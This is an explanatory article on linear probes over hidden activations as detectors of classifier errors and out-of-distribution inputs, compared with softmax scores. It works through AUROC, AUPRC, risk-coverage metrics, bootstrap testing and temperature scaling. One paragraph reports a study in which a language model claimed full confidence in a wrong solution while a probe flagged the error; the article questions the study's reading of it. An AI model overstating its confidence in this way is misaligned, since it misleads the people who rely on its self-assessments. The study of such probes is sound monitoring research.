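# Linear probes on hidden activations as detectors of model errors and out-of-distribution inputs, compared with softmax confidence

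## Errors, unfamiliar inputs and the two places to look for warning signs

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photo or a paragraph of text, and returns one label from a fixed list, along with a probability for every label. It does this even for inputs that look nothing like its training data, and its wrong answers often come with high probabilities. A detector is a second, usually much smaller program that scores how likely the classifier is to fail on each input. It can compute this score from the classifier's output, or it can use a linear probe, a small model trained on the classifier's hidden activations, which are the numbers the classifier computes on the way to its output.

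*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) distinguishes two uses for such a detector. Error detection means predicting whether a trained classifier will get a new example wrong. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means predicting whether the example comes from a different distribution than the training data. The paper tests the same simple score for both, the probability the classifier gives to its top choice, and finds that it beats chance on vision, language and speech tasks. This score takes almost no extra computation, so a probe is worth training only if it improves on the score or adds something to it.

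### One photograph, from pixels to probabilities

A small network that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and ships, for example, receives each photograph as a grid of pixel values. The first layer combines those values using its weights, which are numbers set during training, and passes a new list of numbers to the next layer, which does the same. The list a layer computes for an input is called its hidden activation. Researchers treat it as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per entry.

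The final layer turns the last hidden activation into three raw scores, called logits, one for each label. Say these are 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.1 for ship. The softmax function converts them into probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, and dividing each result by the sum of all three. The probabilities are 0.66 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.10 for ship, so the network outputs "cat".

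An output-based detector uses the probabilities from this last step. It might use the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is 0.66 here, or the entropy, which grows as the probability spreads over more labels. A probe uses the activations from an earlier step, at one of the hidden layers. To build one, researchers run a set of inputs through the frozen network, whose weights no longer change, then store the activations and fit a linear classifier to them. The probe adds a score to each of the network's answers without changing them.

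### Error, loss and unfamiliarity

An error is an answer that differs from the true label. Log loss, a finer measure, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label. For the photograph above, it is 0.42 if the picture shows a cat, 1.42 if it shows a dog and 2.32 if it shows a ship. A high-loss input is one whose log loss exceeds a cut-off the researcher chooses. An OOD input comes from a different distribution than the training data, whether or not the network answers it correctly.

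These properties often occur together, but a detector of one may not detect the others. Some invented outputs for the same network show how the properties can occur separately.

| Photograph | Output for cat / dog / ship | Answer | Log loss | Like the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear picture of a cat | 0.90 / 0.08 / 0.02 | Right | 0.11 | Yes |
| Cat with floppy ears | 0.48 / 0.50 / 0.02 | Wrong | 0.73 | Yes |
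| Dog half hidden by a fence | 0.33 / 0.35 / 0.32 | Right | 1.05 | Yes |
| Badly overexposed ship | 0.04 / 0.06 / 0.90 | Right | 0.11 | No |
| Frog | 0.15 / 0.80 / 0.05 | Wrong, since no label fits | Undefined | No |

The network labels the half-hidden dog correctly, but with a higher loss than the cat it mistakes for a dog. This can only happen with three or more labels. With two, a right answer always has a loss below 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) and a wrong answer has a loss above it, so a cut-off there picks out exactly the errors.

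Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) showed in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that real networks can misclassify familiar inputs and classify unfamiliar ones correctly. One network classified CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 93.7% accuracy, so it misclassified roughly one familiar test image in sixteen. When they brightened the same images, accuracy fell to 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. It is hard to say at what brightness the images stop belonging to the training distribution. Even at a factor of 4, a detector that rejected every brightened image would reject more than a third of them unnecessarily, because the network classified those correctly.

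They also tested how safe a perfect OOD detector would make a classifier. They simulated one using the true familiar-or-unfamiliar labels, then counted how many of the network's errors it caught across 27 OOD datasets and two network designs. The most favourable case is novelty, where the unfamiliar images belong to classes the network never learned, so every answer to them is wrong. Even then, the median share of errors caught was below 93%, because the detector missed every mistake on a familiar image. The exact share depends on the network's accuracy and the number of unfamiliar images in the test, but a perfect OOD detector would still miss errors whenever the network made mistakes on familiar inputs.

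Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, make the same criticism of much of the OOD literature, where researchers promise to catch a classifier's failures but test their detectors against an "outlier" label that ignores the classifier's answer. Their example is a network that tells apes from bears. An ape of a breed missing from the training data is unfamiliar, but the network can still correctly answer "ape", whereas it has no correct answer for a meerkat.

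The choice of label can reverse which detector looks better. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) compares MSP with GradNorm, a detector computed from gradients, on images from the large ImageNet collection. The measure is the share of unfamiliar images a detector accepts when it is set to accept 95% of the familiar ones. MSP did 27.54% worse than GradNorm when the detectors were supposed to accept all familiar images, and 16.55% better when they were supposed to accept only the correctly classified ones. MSP tends to give low scores to familiar images that the network gets wrong. This counts against it in the usual OOD test, although a user who cares about wrong answers would want this behaviour.

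Some loss reflects no fault in the model. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two examples. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. After "Vänern is the largest lake in" there is essentially one good continuation, so a model that spreads its probability widely there lacks a fact that a better model would have. After "Vänern is" there are many good continuations, and no amount of training will reveal which one a particular writer chose. If only two continuations occur, equally often, even a perfect model averages a log loss of 0.69 at that position. The uncertainty that more knowledge would remove is usually called epistemic, and the uncertainty that would remain is called aleatoric.

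A probe trained to predict high loss may do well by detecting open-ended sentences, without detecting any gaps in the model's knowledge. Ahdritz and colleagues trained linear probes on frozen language models to distinguish uncertainty due to open-ended text from uncertainty due to missing knowledge. The true distribution of free text is unknown, so they used a much larger model's confidence as a substitute. This is workable but imperfect, since the larger model also has gaps in its knowledge.

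### What the score is for

A detector's score is useful mostly for ranking inputs. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) describes the standard arrangement, in which the classifier answers when the confidence score reaches a chosen threshold and abstains otherwise. A person or a stronger model can then handle the inputs it declined. The paper also derives the limit for a perfect ranking, which places every right answer above every wrong one. With such a ranking, a classifier that is right 80% of the time could answer 80% of all inputs without a mistake. If it answered 90%, its accuracy on those answers could be at most 0.80/0.90, or about 89%. Real detectors fall short of this limit, partly because some inputs are ambiguous and no score computed from them can predict which answers will be wrong.

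Calibration is separate from how well a confidence score ranks answers by their risk of error. A score is calibrated if, for example, answers scored 0.8 are right 80% of the time. If a classifier with 80% accuracy gives every answer a score of 0.8, its scores are perfectly calibrated but useless for ranking because they are all the same. Halving all the values of a calibrated score that ranks errors well would preserve the ranking but not the calibration. Jaeger and colleagues point out that users can set a threshold without calibrated scores. They can use a validation set (labelled data held back for this purpose) to choose a cut-off that, say, filters out 20% of cases or leaves at most 5% errors among the rest. A doctor needs calibrated scores to read them as probabilities, but not to select the riskiest tenth of cases for review.

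Softmax probabilities illustrate the difference. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, its top choice still received 91% on average. On CIFAR-10 the mean top probability for wrong answers was 80%. Taken at face value these figures are badly misleading. Yet right answers tended to score higher still, and on CIFAR-10 a randomly chosen right answer outscored a randomly chosen wrong one 93% of the time. (This pairwise chance is the AUROC, the measure that most of the research uses.)

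*Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports results for a commercial model on a task with 28 emotion labels. The model assigned labels too readily, and the cut-offs tuned on separate data had a median of 0.86. Its scores still ranked the examples well within each label, with a mean AUROC of 0.873. This AUROC measures how well the scores detect the labels, not the model's own errors. But on eight multiple-choice datasets, accuracy also rose steadily as the evaluators withheld the least confident answers.

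Recalibrating a score therefore cannot do much for error detection. An adjustment that only rescales the scores keeps the inputs in the same order, so a threshold adjusted to match still separates the same inputs. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant, can change the order of a few inputs when there are more than two labels. In tests on CIFAR-100, a harder, 100-class version of CIFAR-10, Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling improved calibration but left the gap from perfect ordering largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced that gap most. They name learned "correctness heads" on hidden representations as another way to change the order, which supports using probes, though their comparison did not include one.

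### From class labels to failures

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) used linear probes to study what information the middle layers of an image network make available, rather than to detect errors. At each layer, they trained a classifier, softmax(*Wh* + *b*), on the hidden activation *h*, with the probe's own weights *W* and offsets *b*. Each probe predicted the same class labels as the network. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points at once, and they blocked the probes' training signal from flowing back into the network so that training the probes did not change it.

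In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, a probe after the first of 16 blocks misclassified 94% of held-out ImageNet images. The error fell to 51% after the thirteenth block and 31% after the last. Alain and Bengio attribute the improvement to the network arranging information into a form that a simple classifier can use. They noted that the improvement looks paradoxical, because each layer works only from the previous layer's output and so can lose information about the image but not add any. To illustrate their explanation, they compare a picture of a lion with the same picture as raw bytes. The bytes hold more information, but only the picture helps a person recognize the danger quickly.

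A network computes its output from its activations, so they hold at least as much information about a coming failure as the output does. A linear probe may still fail to extract it. With two labels, for example, the network's confidence rises with the last activation's distance from the boundary between them, whichever side it is on. A linear score rises in only one direction, so it cannot reproduce that distance, and a probe can therefore detect failures less accurately than MSP.

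Alain and Bengio noted that a probe could predict labels other than the original classes. A researcher can therefore turn a probe into an error detector by training it on a yes-or-no label for whether the frozen model answered correctly. The probe is then *p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this formula, with a separate probe for each layer. The target can also be log loss or a label for whether the input is familiar. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) also fits one probe per layer and keeps the probes linear on purpose, because a linear probe succeeds only if a flat boundary in activation space separates the sound cases from the faulty ones.

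*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a small language model's solutions to two mathematics problems, one correct and one that used 30 for the number of days in a week. Asked how sure it was, the model answered 5 out of 5 both times, but an error probe scored the correct solution 0.004 and the faulty one 0.932. The paper interprets this as the model knowing it is wrong and not admitting it. Two selected examples are too few to support that interpretation, and they compare the probe with confidence stated in words, not with the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens. An older experiment by Alain and Bengio gives another reason for caution. They attached probes to a digit classifier before it had any training, and its random layers still reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2%. Because a probe does some of the learning itself, its success shows that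 the activations contain information it can use, but not whether the network itself computes or uses anything like an error signal.

Theory gives some reason to question whether probes should outperform the softmax output at all. If the true label of the example photograph occurred with the frequencies in the output (0.66, 0.24 and 0.10), the average log loss would be 0.85, which is the entropy of that output. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, treat this entropy as the model's own estimate of its loss and study when a separate predictor can estimate the loss more accurately. Some of their predictors receive only the output, some also receive the input, and the strongest receive internal representations as well. For classification with two labels, they prove that improving on the entropy by a real margin amounts to finding a group of inputs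 on which the model's probabilities are systematically off. A probe that clearly outperforms the output has therefore also located a flaw that the developer could try to repair, and an ideally trained model would have no such flaw. The theorem concerns the squared error of a loss estimate, not the ranking of inputs, so it does not settle how much better a probe should rank failures in practice.

Experiments have to establish whether activations give better warning signs than the output, and they need to measure two things. The first is whether a score from the activations ranks failures above successes more reliably than a score from the output of the same frozen model, on the same inputs. The second is whether the activations still help once a detector has made full use of the output. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) defines this incremental gain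 as AUROC(*S* + *H*) − AUROC(*S*), where *S* is a detector trained on everything available outside the model's hidden layers and *H* is the contribution of the activations. A probe can score very well alone and still have a gain close to zero if the output already contains the same warning.

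## How AUROC and AUPRC score a detector

A probe and a softmax score each rank the same inputs from most to least suspect, and AUROC and AUPRC each summarise such a ranking in one number. When failures become rarer but no harder to spot, AUROC stays the same and AUPRC falls. Much of the argument over which metric to report comes from this difference.

### Ten ranked answers

Suppose a user flags every answer whose score exceeds some threshold. If errors are the positive class, a flagged error is a true positive (TP) and a flagged correct answer is a false positive (FP). An error that the detector misses is a false negative (FN), and a correct answer that it leaves alone is a true negative (TN). Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, give the standard formulas for the rates that follow from these counts:

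- True positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is TP / (TP + FN), the share of all errors that the detector flags.
- False positive rate (FPR) is FP / (FP + TN), the share of all correct answers that the detector flags.
- Precision is TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged answers that really are errors.

Take ten answers, ranked from most to least suspect, with E for an error and C for a correct answer:

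E C E C C E C C C C

Flagging the top three answers on the list catches two of the three errors but also flags one of the seven correct answers. Flagging each further answer raises either the share of errors caught or the share of correct answers flagged.

| Answers flagged | Errors caught | Recall | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
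| 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against FPR at every threshold, and AUROC is the area under it. AUROC also equals the fraction of error-correct pairs in which the error ranks higher. Three errors and seven correct answers make 21 pairs. The first error outranks all seven correct answers, the second outranks six and the third outranks four, so AUROC is 17/21, or 0.81. A tie counts as half a pair. Ties matter for softmax scores, because rounding can leave many confident answers with the same top probability of 1.00. Saito and Rehmsmeier note that some plotting tools average over the possible orders of tied inputs, while others place the negatives first, which lowers the score.

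AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall. Researchers usually estimate it by average precision, the mean of the precision values at the ranks where the errors appear. Here the errors appear at ranks 1, 3 and 6, so average precision is (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/6) / 3, or 0.72. This calculation also avoids the common mistake of joining points on the precision-recall curve with straight lines, which is correct only on a ROC plot.

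A random ordering has an expected AUROC of 0.5. Its AUPRC is about the base rate, which is 0.30 in this list.

### When errors become rarer

Replacing each correct answer with ten copies that have the same score gives a list of 73 answers, with ten correct ones between the first and second errors, twenty between the second and third, and forty at the end.

| | Original list | Correct answers copied ten times |
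|---|---|---|
| Base rate of errors | 3/10 = 0.30 | 3/73 = 0.04 |
| AUROC | 17/21 = 0.81 | 170/210 = 0.81 |
| Average precision | (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/6) / 3 = 0.72 | (1/1 + 2/12 + 3/33) / 3 = 0.42 |

The detector separates errors from correct answers exactly as well as before, so its AUROC is unchanged. But a reviewer must now read 33 answers instead of six to catch all three errors, and the fall in average precision reflects that extra work. Relative to chance, average precision rises from 2.4 times the base rate in the short list to about ten times in the long one, so an AUPRC means little without its base rate.

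The same effect appears in Hendrycks and Gimpel's results for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Their network misclassified 169 of 10,000 test images (1.69%), and MSP detected those errors with an AUROC of 97%. Its AUPRC was 48% with errors as the positive class and 100% with correct answers as the positive class, where random orderings would score 1.7% and 98% respectively. The 100% is therefore only two percentage points above chance, while the 48% is about 28 times chance. AUROC was the same in both cases because swapping the classes and reversing the scores leaves the order within every pair unchanged.

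A paper that reports AUPRC therefore has to state the positive class and the base rate. Without them, comparisons across datasets can also mislead. On CIFAR-100, where the network got 21% of images wrong, the AUPRC for errors was 62, which was higher than on MNIST even though the AUROC was ten points lower.

In studies of high-loss inputs, the researcher sets the base rate by choosing the loss cut-off. If the tenth of inputs with the highest loss count as positives, the base rate is 10%, and a stricter cut-off lowers it. A stricter cut-off may also change AUROC, because the positives are then a different and probably more extreme set of inputs.

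Researchers often build OOD test sets with similar numbers of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's image experiments, unfamiliar inputs made up between 48% and 80% of each test set. A deployed system may receive far fewer unfamiliar inputs, so a larger share of its flags could be wrong than in a balanced test. Saito and Rehmsmeier simulated a classifier that had a recall of 0.5 and an FPR of 0.16 at one threshold. With 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, it flagged 500 true positives and 160 false ones, so about three in four flags were right. With 1,000 positives and 10,000 negatives, it flagged 500 true positives and 1,600 false ones, so only about one in four was right.

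If *b* is the base rate, precision equals *b* × TPR / (*b* × TPR + (1 − *b*) × FPR). At MNIST's error rate of 1.7%, the same recall (TPR) and FPR would give a precision of about 5%. A reader who knows both rates can calculate precision for any base rate, but an AUPRC from a balanced test set does not give enough information to do so. The calculation assumes that only the base rate changes. If the new positives are also harder to detect, recall changes too.

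### The dispute over rare positives

Errors are usually a minority of a good model's answers, so it matters how a metric handles rare positives. Saito and Rehmsmeier argue for precision-recall plots. In their simulation, two classifiers had the same AUROC of 0.8, but one ranked more of its positives at the very top. That classifier had the higher AUPRC on both balanced and imbalanced data.

They also retested five programs that predict where genomes contain genes for microRNAs, which are small regulatory molecules. One test set held 111 real genes among 13,555 candidates. RNAmicro had the best AUROC (0.886, against 0.772 for MiRFinder), but MiRFinder had the best AUPRC (0.106, against 0.054 for RNAmicro). A biologist who can check only the most promising candidates would probably want MiRFinder, though AUROC alone would have favored RNAmicro.

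Many researchers have concluded from such results that AUPRC is more informative than AUROC under severe imbalance. *VAE-Inf* (2026), for example, cites Saito and Rehmsmeier for this claim. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) explains that when negatives are plentiful, a large number of false alarms can raise the FPR only slightly. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects AUROC for the same reason, since its method has to limit the proportion of false positives among the detections.

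McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the general rule. They prove that the two metrics can be written in nearly the same form:

AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(*t*)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − *b*) × E[FPR(*t*) / *F*(*t*)]

Here *t* is the score of a randomly chosen positive, E is the average over all positives, and *F*(*t*) is the share of all inputs that score above *t*. In the ten-answer list, the FPRs at the three errors are 0, 1/7 and 3/7. Their average is 4/21, so the AUROC is 1 − 4/21 = 17/21. AUPRC divides each FPR by *F*(*t*), which is small near the top of the list, so false alarms there lower AUPRC much more than false alarms further down.

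In the list, a correct answer sits directly above an error at ranks 2 and 3 and again at ranks 5 and 6. Swapping either pair raises AUROC by 1/21, to 0.86. Swapping the upper pair raises average precision from 0.72 to 0.83, but swapping the lower pair raises it only to 0.76. McDermott and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in general, for any base rate. They conclude that the choice of metric should depend on which mistakes matter to the user, not on class imbalance alone.

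They therefore recommend AUROC for comparing models without a particular use in mind, since no mistake then takes priority over another. They also recommend it when a missed positive does serious harm, as in cancer screening, because missed positives rank low in the list. They recommend AUPRC when false alarms are expensive and only the top of the list leads to action, as when choosing a few molecules for expensive laboratory tests. These recommendations don't justify leaving either metric out of a paper.

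AUPRC can also favor groups with higher base rates when a test set mixes groups. McDermott and colleagues simulated a population in which 5% of one group and 1% of the other were positive. They repeatedly shuffled the ranking at random and kept the version with the best AUROC or the best AUPRC. Selecting by AUROC improved the ranking within both groups, while selecting by AUPRC improved it within the 5% group and worsened it within the 1% group. On four real datasets, the results were mixed where the groups had similar base rates and clearer where the rates differed more. If a test set mixes easy and hard questions, the AUPRC of a model-error detector could similarly depend mostly on how well it ranks answers to the hard ones.

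McDermott and colleagues also searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claim AUPRC is better under class imbalance. Of these, 167 cited no source, and 135 of the others cited only papers that do not make the claim.

The two sides disagree less than it appears, because they address different questions. Saito and Rehmsmeier mainly consider what a reader can infer from a plot, and they are right that users can tell little from an AUROC of 0.97 about how many false alarms they will face. McDermott and colleagues consider how to choose between models, where the ranking matters more than the size of the scores. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a study of software that looks for early cancer in the oesophagus, accepts their conclusion that neither metric is always preferable, and adds that neither shows the burden of false positives on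 clinicians.

The dispute is also irrelevant to many comparisons. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier work showing that if one detector's ROC curve lies above another's at every point, its precision-recall curve does too. AUROC and AUPRC can therefore rank two detectors differently on the same inputs only when the curves cross. For a probe and a softmax score on one frozen model, AUROC is a sensible main measure, and AUPRC is a useful addition when a person will review only the most suspect answers. If the two measures favor different detectors, one detector is better at the top of the ranked list and the other is better further down.

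### Fixed thresholds and risk-coverage curves

Some papers report a single point on the ROC curve, the false positive rate (FPR) when the threshold is just low enough to catch 95% of the positives. The ten-answer list has only three errors, so reaching 95% recall means catching all three. This also flags three of the seven correct answers, giving an FPR of 3/7, or about 0.43.

This measure depends on which class is treated as positive, though not on the base rate. Many OOD papers treat the familiar inputs as positives, as in the comparison of MSP with GradNorm. If correct answers are the positives in the ten-answer list, the detector has to accept all seven of them. It then also accepts two of the three errors, because they rank as less suspect than at least one correct answer, and the result is 0.67. AUROC is 0.81 whichever class is positive. The measure can also be unstable because it depends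 on a few low-ranking positives. On MNIST, with 169 errors, the ninth least suspect error would set the threshold.

A risk-coverage curve describes a classifier that may decline to answer. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) defines coverage as the share of inputs the classifier answers, and selective risk as the error rate among those answers. In the ten-answer list, answering only the four least suspect inputs gives a coverage of 40% and a risk of zero. The fifth answer is wrong, so including it raises the risk to 20%. The risk is 25% at a coverage of 80% and 30% when the classifier answers everything. Ding and colleagues prefer this curve because coverage shows directly how much work goes to a human reviewer or a larger model.

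The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) averages selective risk over all levels of coverage, and lower values are better. Traub and colleagues object that it gives too much weight to the most confident errors. An error among the first few accepted answers makes up a large share of them, and it still counts toward the risk at every higher level of coverage. On CIFAR-10 they compared a score from a network trained with an option to abstain against the entropy of a network run repeatedly with random units switched off. The abstaining network had higher accuracy and ranked errors better, but the other network had the better AURC. A few confident errors on ambiguous or mislabelled images, out of 446 errors in total, caused the reversal.

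Their alternative, AUGRC, counts the accepted errors as a share of all inputs, including the ones the classifier declined. It can be calculated from AUROC and accuracy:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ × (1 − accuracy)²

For the ten-answer list this gives 0.040 + 0.045 = 0.085, so averaged over all possible thresholds, 8.5% of inputs would be errors that the detector let through. Even a perfect ordering would leave the second term, 0.045. In a comparison of 13 confidence scores on six datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three scores on five datasets.

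When a probe and MSP are compared on the same frozen model, accuracy is fixed. The formula then implies that the detector with the higher AUROC always has the lower AUGRC, so both measures rank the two detectors the same way. AUGRC becomes more useful when accuracy also varies.

### Why scores from different models are hard to compare

*Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020) concludes that researchers cannot directly compare AUROC or AUPRC for error detection across models, because the positives are each model's own errors, so the detection problem differs from model to model.

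Suppose a second model gives the same answers as in the ten-answer list, with the same scores, except that it gets the second most suspect input wrong. Its list reads E E E C C E C C C C. Accuracy drops from 70% to 60%, but AUROC rises from 0.81 to 0.92 because the new error is near the top of the list, where a detector should rank errors. AUGRC worsens from 0.085 to 0.100, as it should for a less accurate model.

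Ding and colleagues did the same with a real network. They trained a DenseNet image classifier on CIFAR-10, then counted some of its least confident correct answers as wrong.

| Correct answers turned into errors | Accuracy (%) | AUROC (%) | AUPRC for errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.30 | 93.71 | 43.36 |
| 20 | 95.10 | 94.17 | 52.36 |
| 100 | 94.30 | 95.80 | 72.80 |
| 300 | 92.30 | 98.08 | 91.64 |

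A classifier that is never better and sometimes worse seems to have a much better detector. AUPRC changes the most because the extra errors also raise the base rate. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) reports that, for trained models, differences in AUPRC were typically about as large as differences in classification performance, which made it hard to tell whether a higher AUPRC came from better detection or more errors.

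*What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) responds that the constructed example is unrealistic. Across 523 ImageNet classifiers, the rank correlation between AUROC and accuracy was only 0.03, and the model with the highest AUROC had the fourth highest accuracy. So in practice, less accurate models do not automatically get a higher AUROC. But each model has its own set of errors, so a low correlation across models does not ensure that any particular comparison is fair.

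The problem also affects detectors that change the model's answers, such as an average over several networks. It does not affect a comparison of a probe and MSP on one frozen model, because both rank the same answers and are scored against the same labels. Most OOD tests also avoid it. Ashukha and colleagues note that whether an input is OOD does not depend on the model, so every model faces the same detection problem.

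### How certain is a difference?

An AUROC from a test set is an estimate, and its precision depends heavily on the size of the rarer class. MNIST has 10,000 test images, but the AUROC for error detection averages over only 169 errors. Another sample of digits would contain different errors and give a somewhat different AUROC.

The bootstrap estimates this variation by reusing the test set. A researcher draws inputs at random, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original, so some inputs appear several times and others not at all. The researcher repeats this thousands of times and recalculates the metric for each sample. The middle 95% of the resulting values form an approximate confidence interval. The method needs a test set with enough positives. About 3% of resamples from the ten-answer list would contain no errors, which would leave AUROC undefined.

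A paired bootstrap is a better test of whether a probe outperforms MSP than comparing a separate interval for each AUROC. It calculates both AUROCs on each resample and records the difference. A resample with many difficult errors tends to lower both AUROCs, so the difference usually varies less than either value alone. Separate intervals ignore this shared variation and may overlap even when the probe does better in nearly every resample.

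Li and colleagues used 20,000 paired resamples to measure how much hidden activations add to a fitted output baseline. On 1,750 multiple-choice questions answered by one language model, the 95% interval for this gain ran from 0.019 to 0.039. On a test of that size, a difference of 0.005 between two detectors could easily be due to chance.

Resampling single records is a mistake when several of them share a question. If a researcher samples five answers to each of 1,000 questions, and the model tends to get all five right or all five wrong, the 5,000 records hold little more information than 1,000 would. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing language models, cites earlier work in which accounting for such repetition made standard errors more than three times as large. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, tripling them is equivalent to having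 a ninth of the records. That figure comes from evaluations of models, not detectors, but repeated questions can also make a detector's AUROC look more precise than it is.

The remedy is to draw whole questions, keeping each question's records together. Li and colleagues did this for a task with several responses per prompt, so a prompt drawn twice contributed all of its responses twice. The same approach works for other groups, such as photographs of one patient or tokens from one document.

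In a significance test run across bootstrap samples, almost any difference will be significant with enough resamples, however small the original test set. The width of a bootstrap interval does not shrink as resamples are added. Traub and colleagues used such a test to compare confidence scores, running a Wilcoxon signed-rank test on 500 resamples and correcting for the number of comparisons.

Resampling the test set also does not retrain the probe, so the interval omits the variation that would come from training it on other data. Li and colleagues split their data into training and test sets three times and averaged the results. Reporting each split's result separately lets readers see whether the probe's advantage depends on one lucky split.

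## Softmax scores and what they leave out

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is one of several scores that take almost no extra computation to get from a classifier's logits. Each score reduces the output to one number, and a probe may recover some of the information lost.

### Five scores from one set of logits

For *K* labels with logits *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, the softmax probability of label *i* is *p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ). The table lists five common scores and their values for the earlier example photograph, whose logits are 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.1 for ship. All logarithms are natural, so entropy is in nats.

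| Score | Formula | Value | More suspect when |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | largest *p*ᵢ | 0.66 | low |
| Entropy | −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ | 0.85 | high |
| Top-two margin | largest *p*ᵢ minus second largest | 0.42 | low |
| Maximum logit | largest *z*ᵢ | 2.0 | low |
| Energy | −ln Σ exp(*z*ᵢ) | −2.42 | high |

With two labels, MSP, entropy and the margin always put inputs in the same order, because all three depend only on the larger probability. With more labels they can disagree. MSP and the margin are both lower for an output of (0.48, 0.47, 0.05) than for (0.50, 0.25, 0.25), so they rank the first as more suspect. Entropy ranks the second as more suspect, at 1.04 against 0.86. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that the choice mattered little in their experiments. They also scored inputs by the divergence of the softmax distribution from a uniform one, which equals ln *K* minus the entropy, and the AUROCs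 were highly correlated with those of MSP.

### The 2016 baseline

Hendrycks and Gimpel scored each test input by its maximum softmax probability, the probability the model assigned to its predicted class, with no extra training. To test out-of-distribution detection, they combined the test set with inputs from other datasets or inputs made of random noise.

| Task | Error rate (%) | AUROC for errors (%) | Unfamiliar inputs | AUROC for unfamiliar inputs (%) |
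|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1.7 | 97 | Other characters, grey photographs, noise | 91 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 5.0 | 93 | Scenes, noise | 96 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 20.7 | 87 | Scenes, noise | 90 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 11.9 | 82 | Product reviews, critics' snippets | 94 |
| Newsgroup posts, 15 subjects | 7.3 | 89 | Posts on five other subjects | 75 |
| Parts of speech in newspaper text | 3.7 | 96 | Weblogs | 61 |

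The weakest result came from weblogs, which are close in style to newspaper text. The classifier gave weblog words a mean top probability of 93%. Tweets are less like newspaper text, and MSP detected them with an AUROC of 80%.

The MNIST classifier, a network with three 256-unit layers, was more confident on random Gaussian noise (91% on average) than on the digits it misclassified (86%). MSP still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 90%. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute these inflated probabilities to the exponential in softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. With two labels, a gap of 2 between the logits gives a top probability of 0.88, and a gap of 5 gives 0.99. An unfamiliar input can therefore get a probability near 1 even if one logit is only moderately higher than the others.

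### Temperature scaling

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, popularised temperature scaling as a correction for inflated probabilities. At a temperature of *T*, the probability of label *i* is:

*p*ᵢ(*T*) = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

A temperature *T* above 1 spreads the probability more evenly across the classes. Researchers choose the *T* that gives the lowest log loss on held-out labelled inputs. The largest logit remains the largest, so the classifier's answers and accuracy stay the same. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that no other linear rescaling of the logits always preserves the answers.

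Temperature scaling cut the calibration error of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 1.26%. Guo and colleagues measured this error by sorting answers into 15 bands by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. They link networks' overconfidence before scaling to training, because a network that already classifies nearly all its training images correctly can reduce its training loss further only by becoming more confident. In one CIFAR-100 run, log loss on the test images worsened late in training even as the error rate fell from 29% to 27%.

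With three labels, temperature scaling can change which of two inputs looks more suspect. Suppose two inputs have logits (4, 2, 2) and (4, 3, −6). At a temperature of 1, their maximum softmax probabilities are 0.79 and 0.73, so the second looks more suspect. At a temperature of 2, they are 0.58 and 0.62, so the first does.

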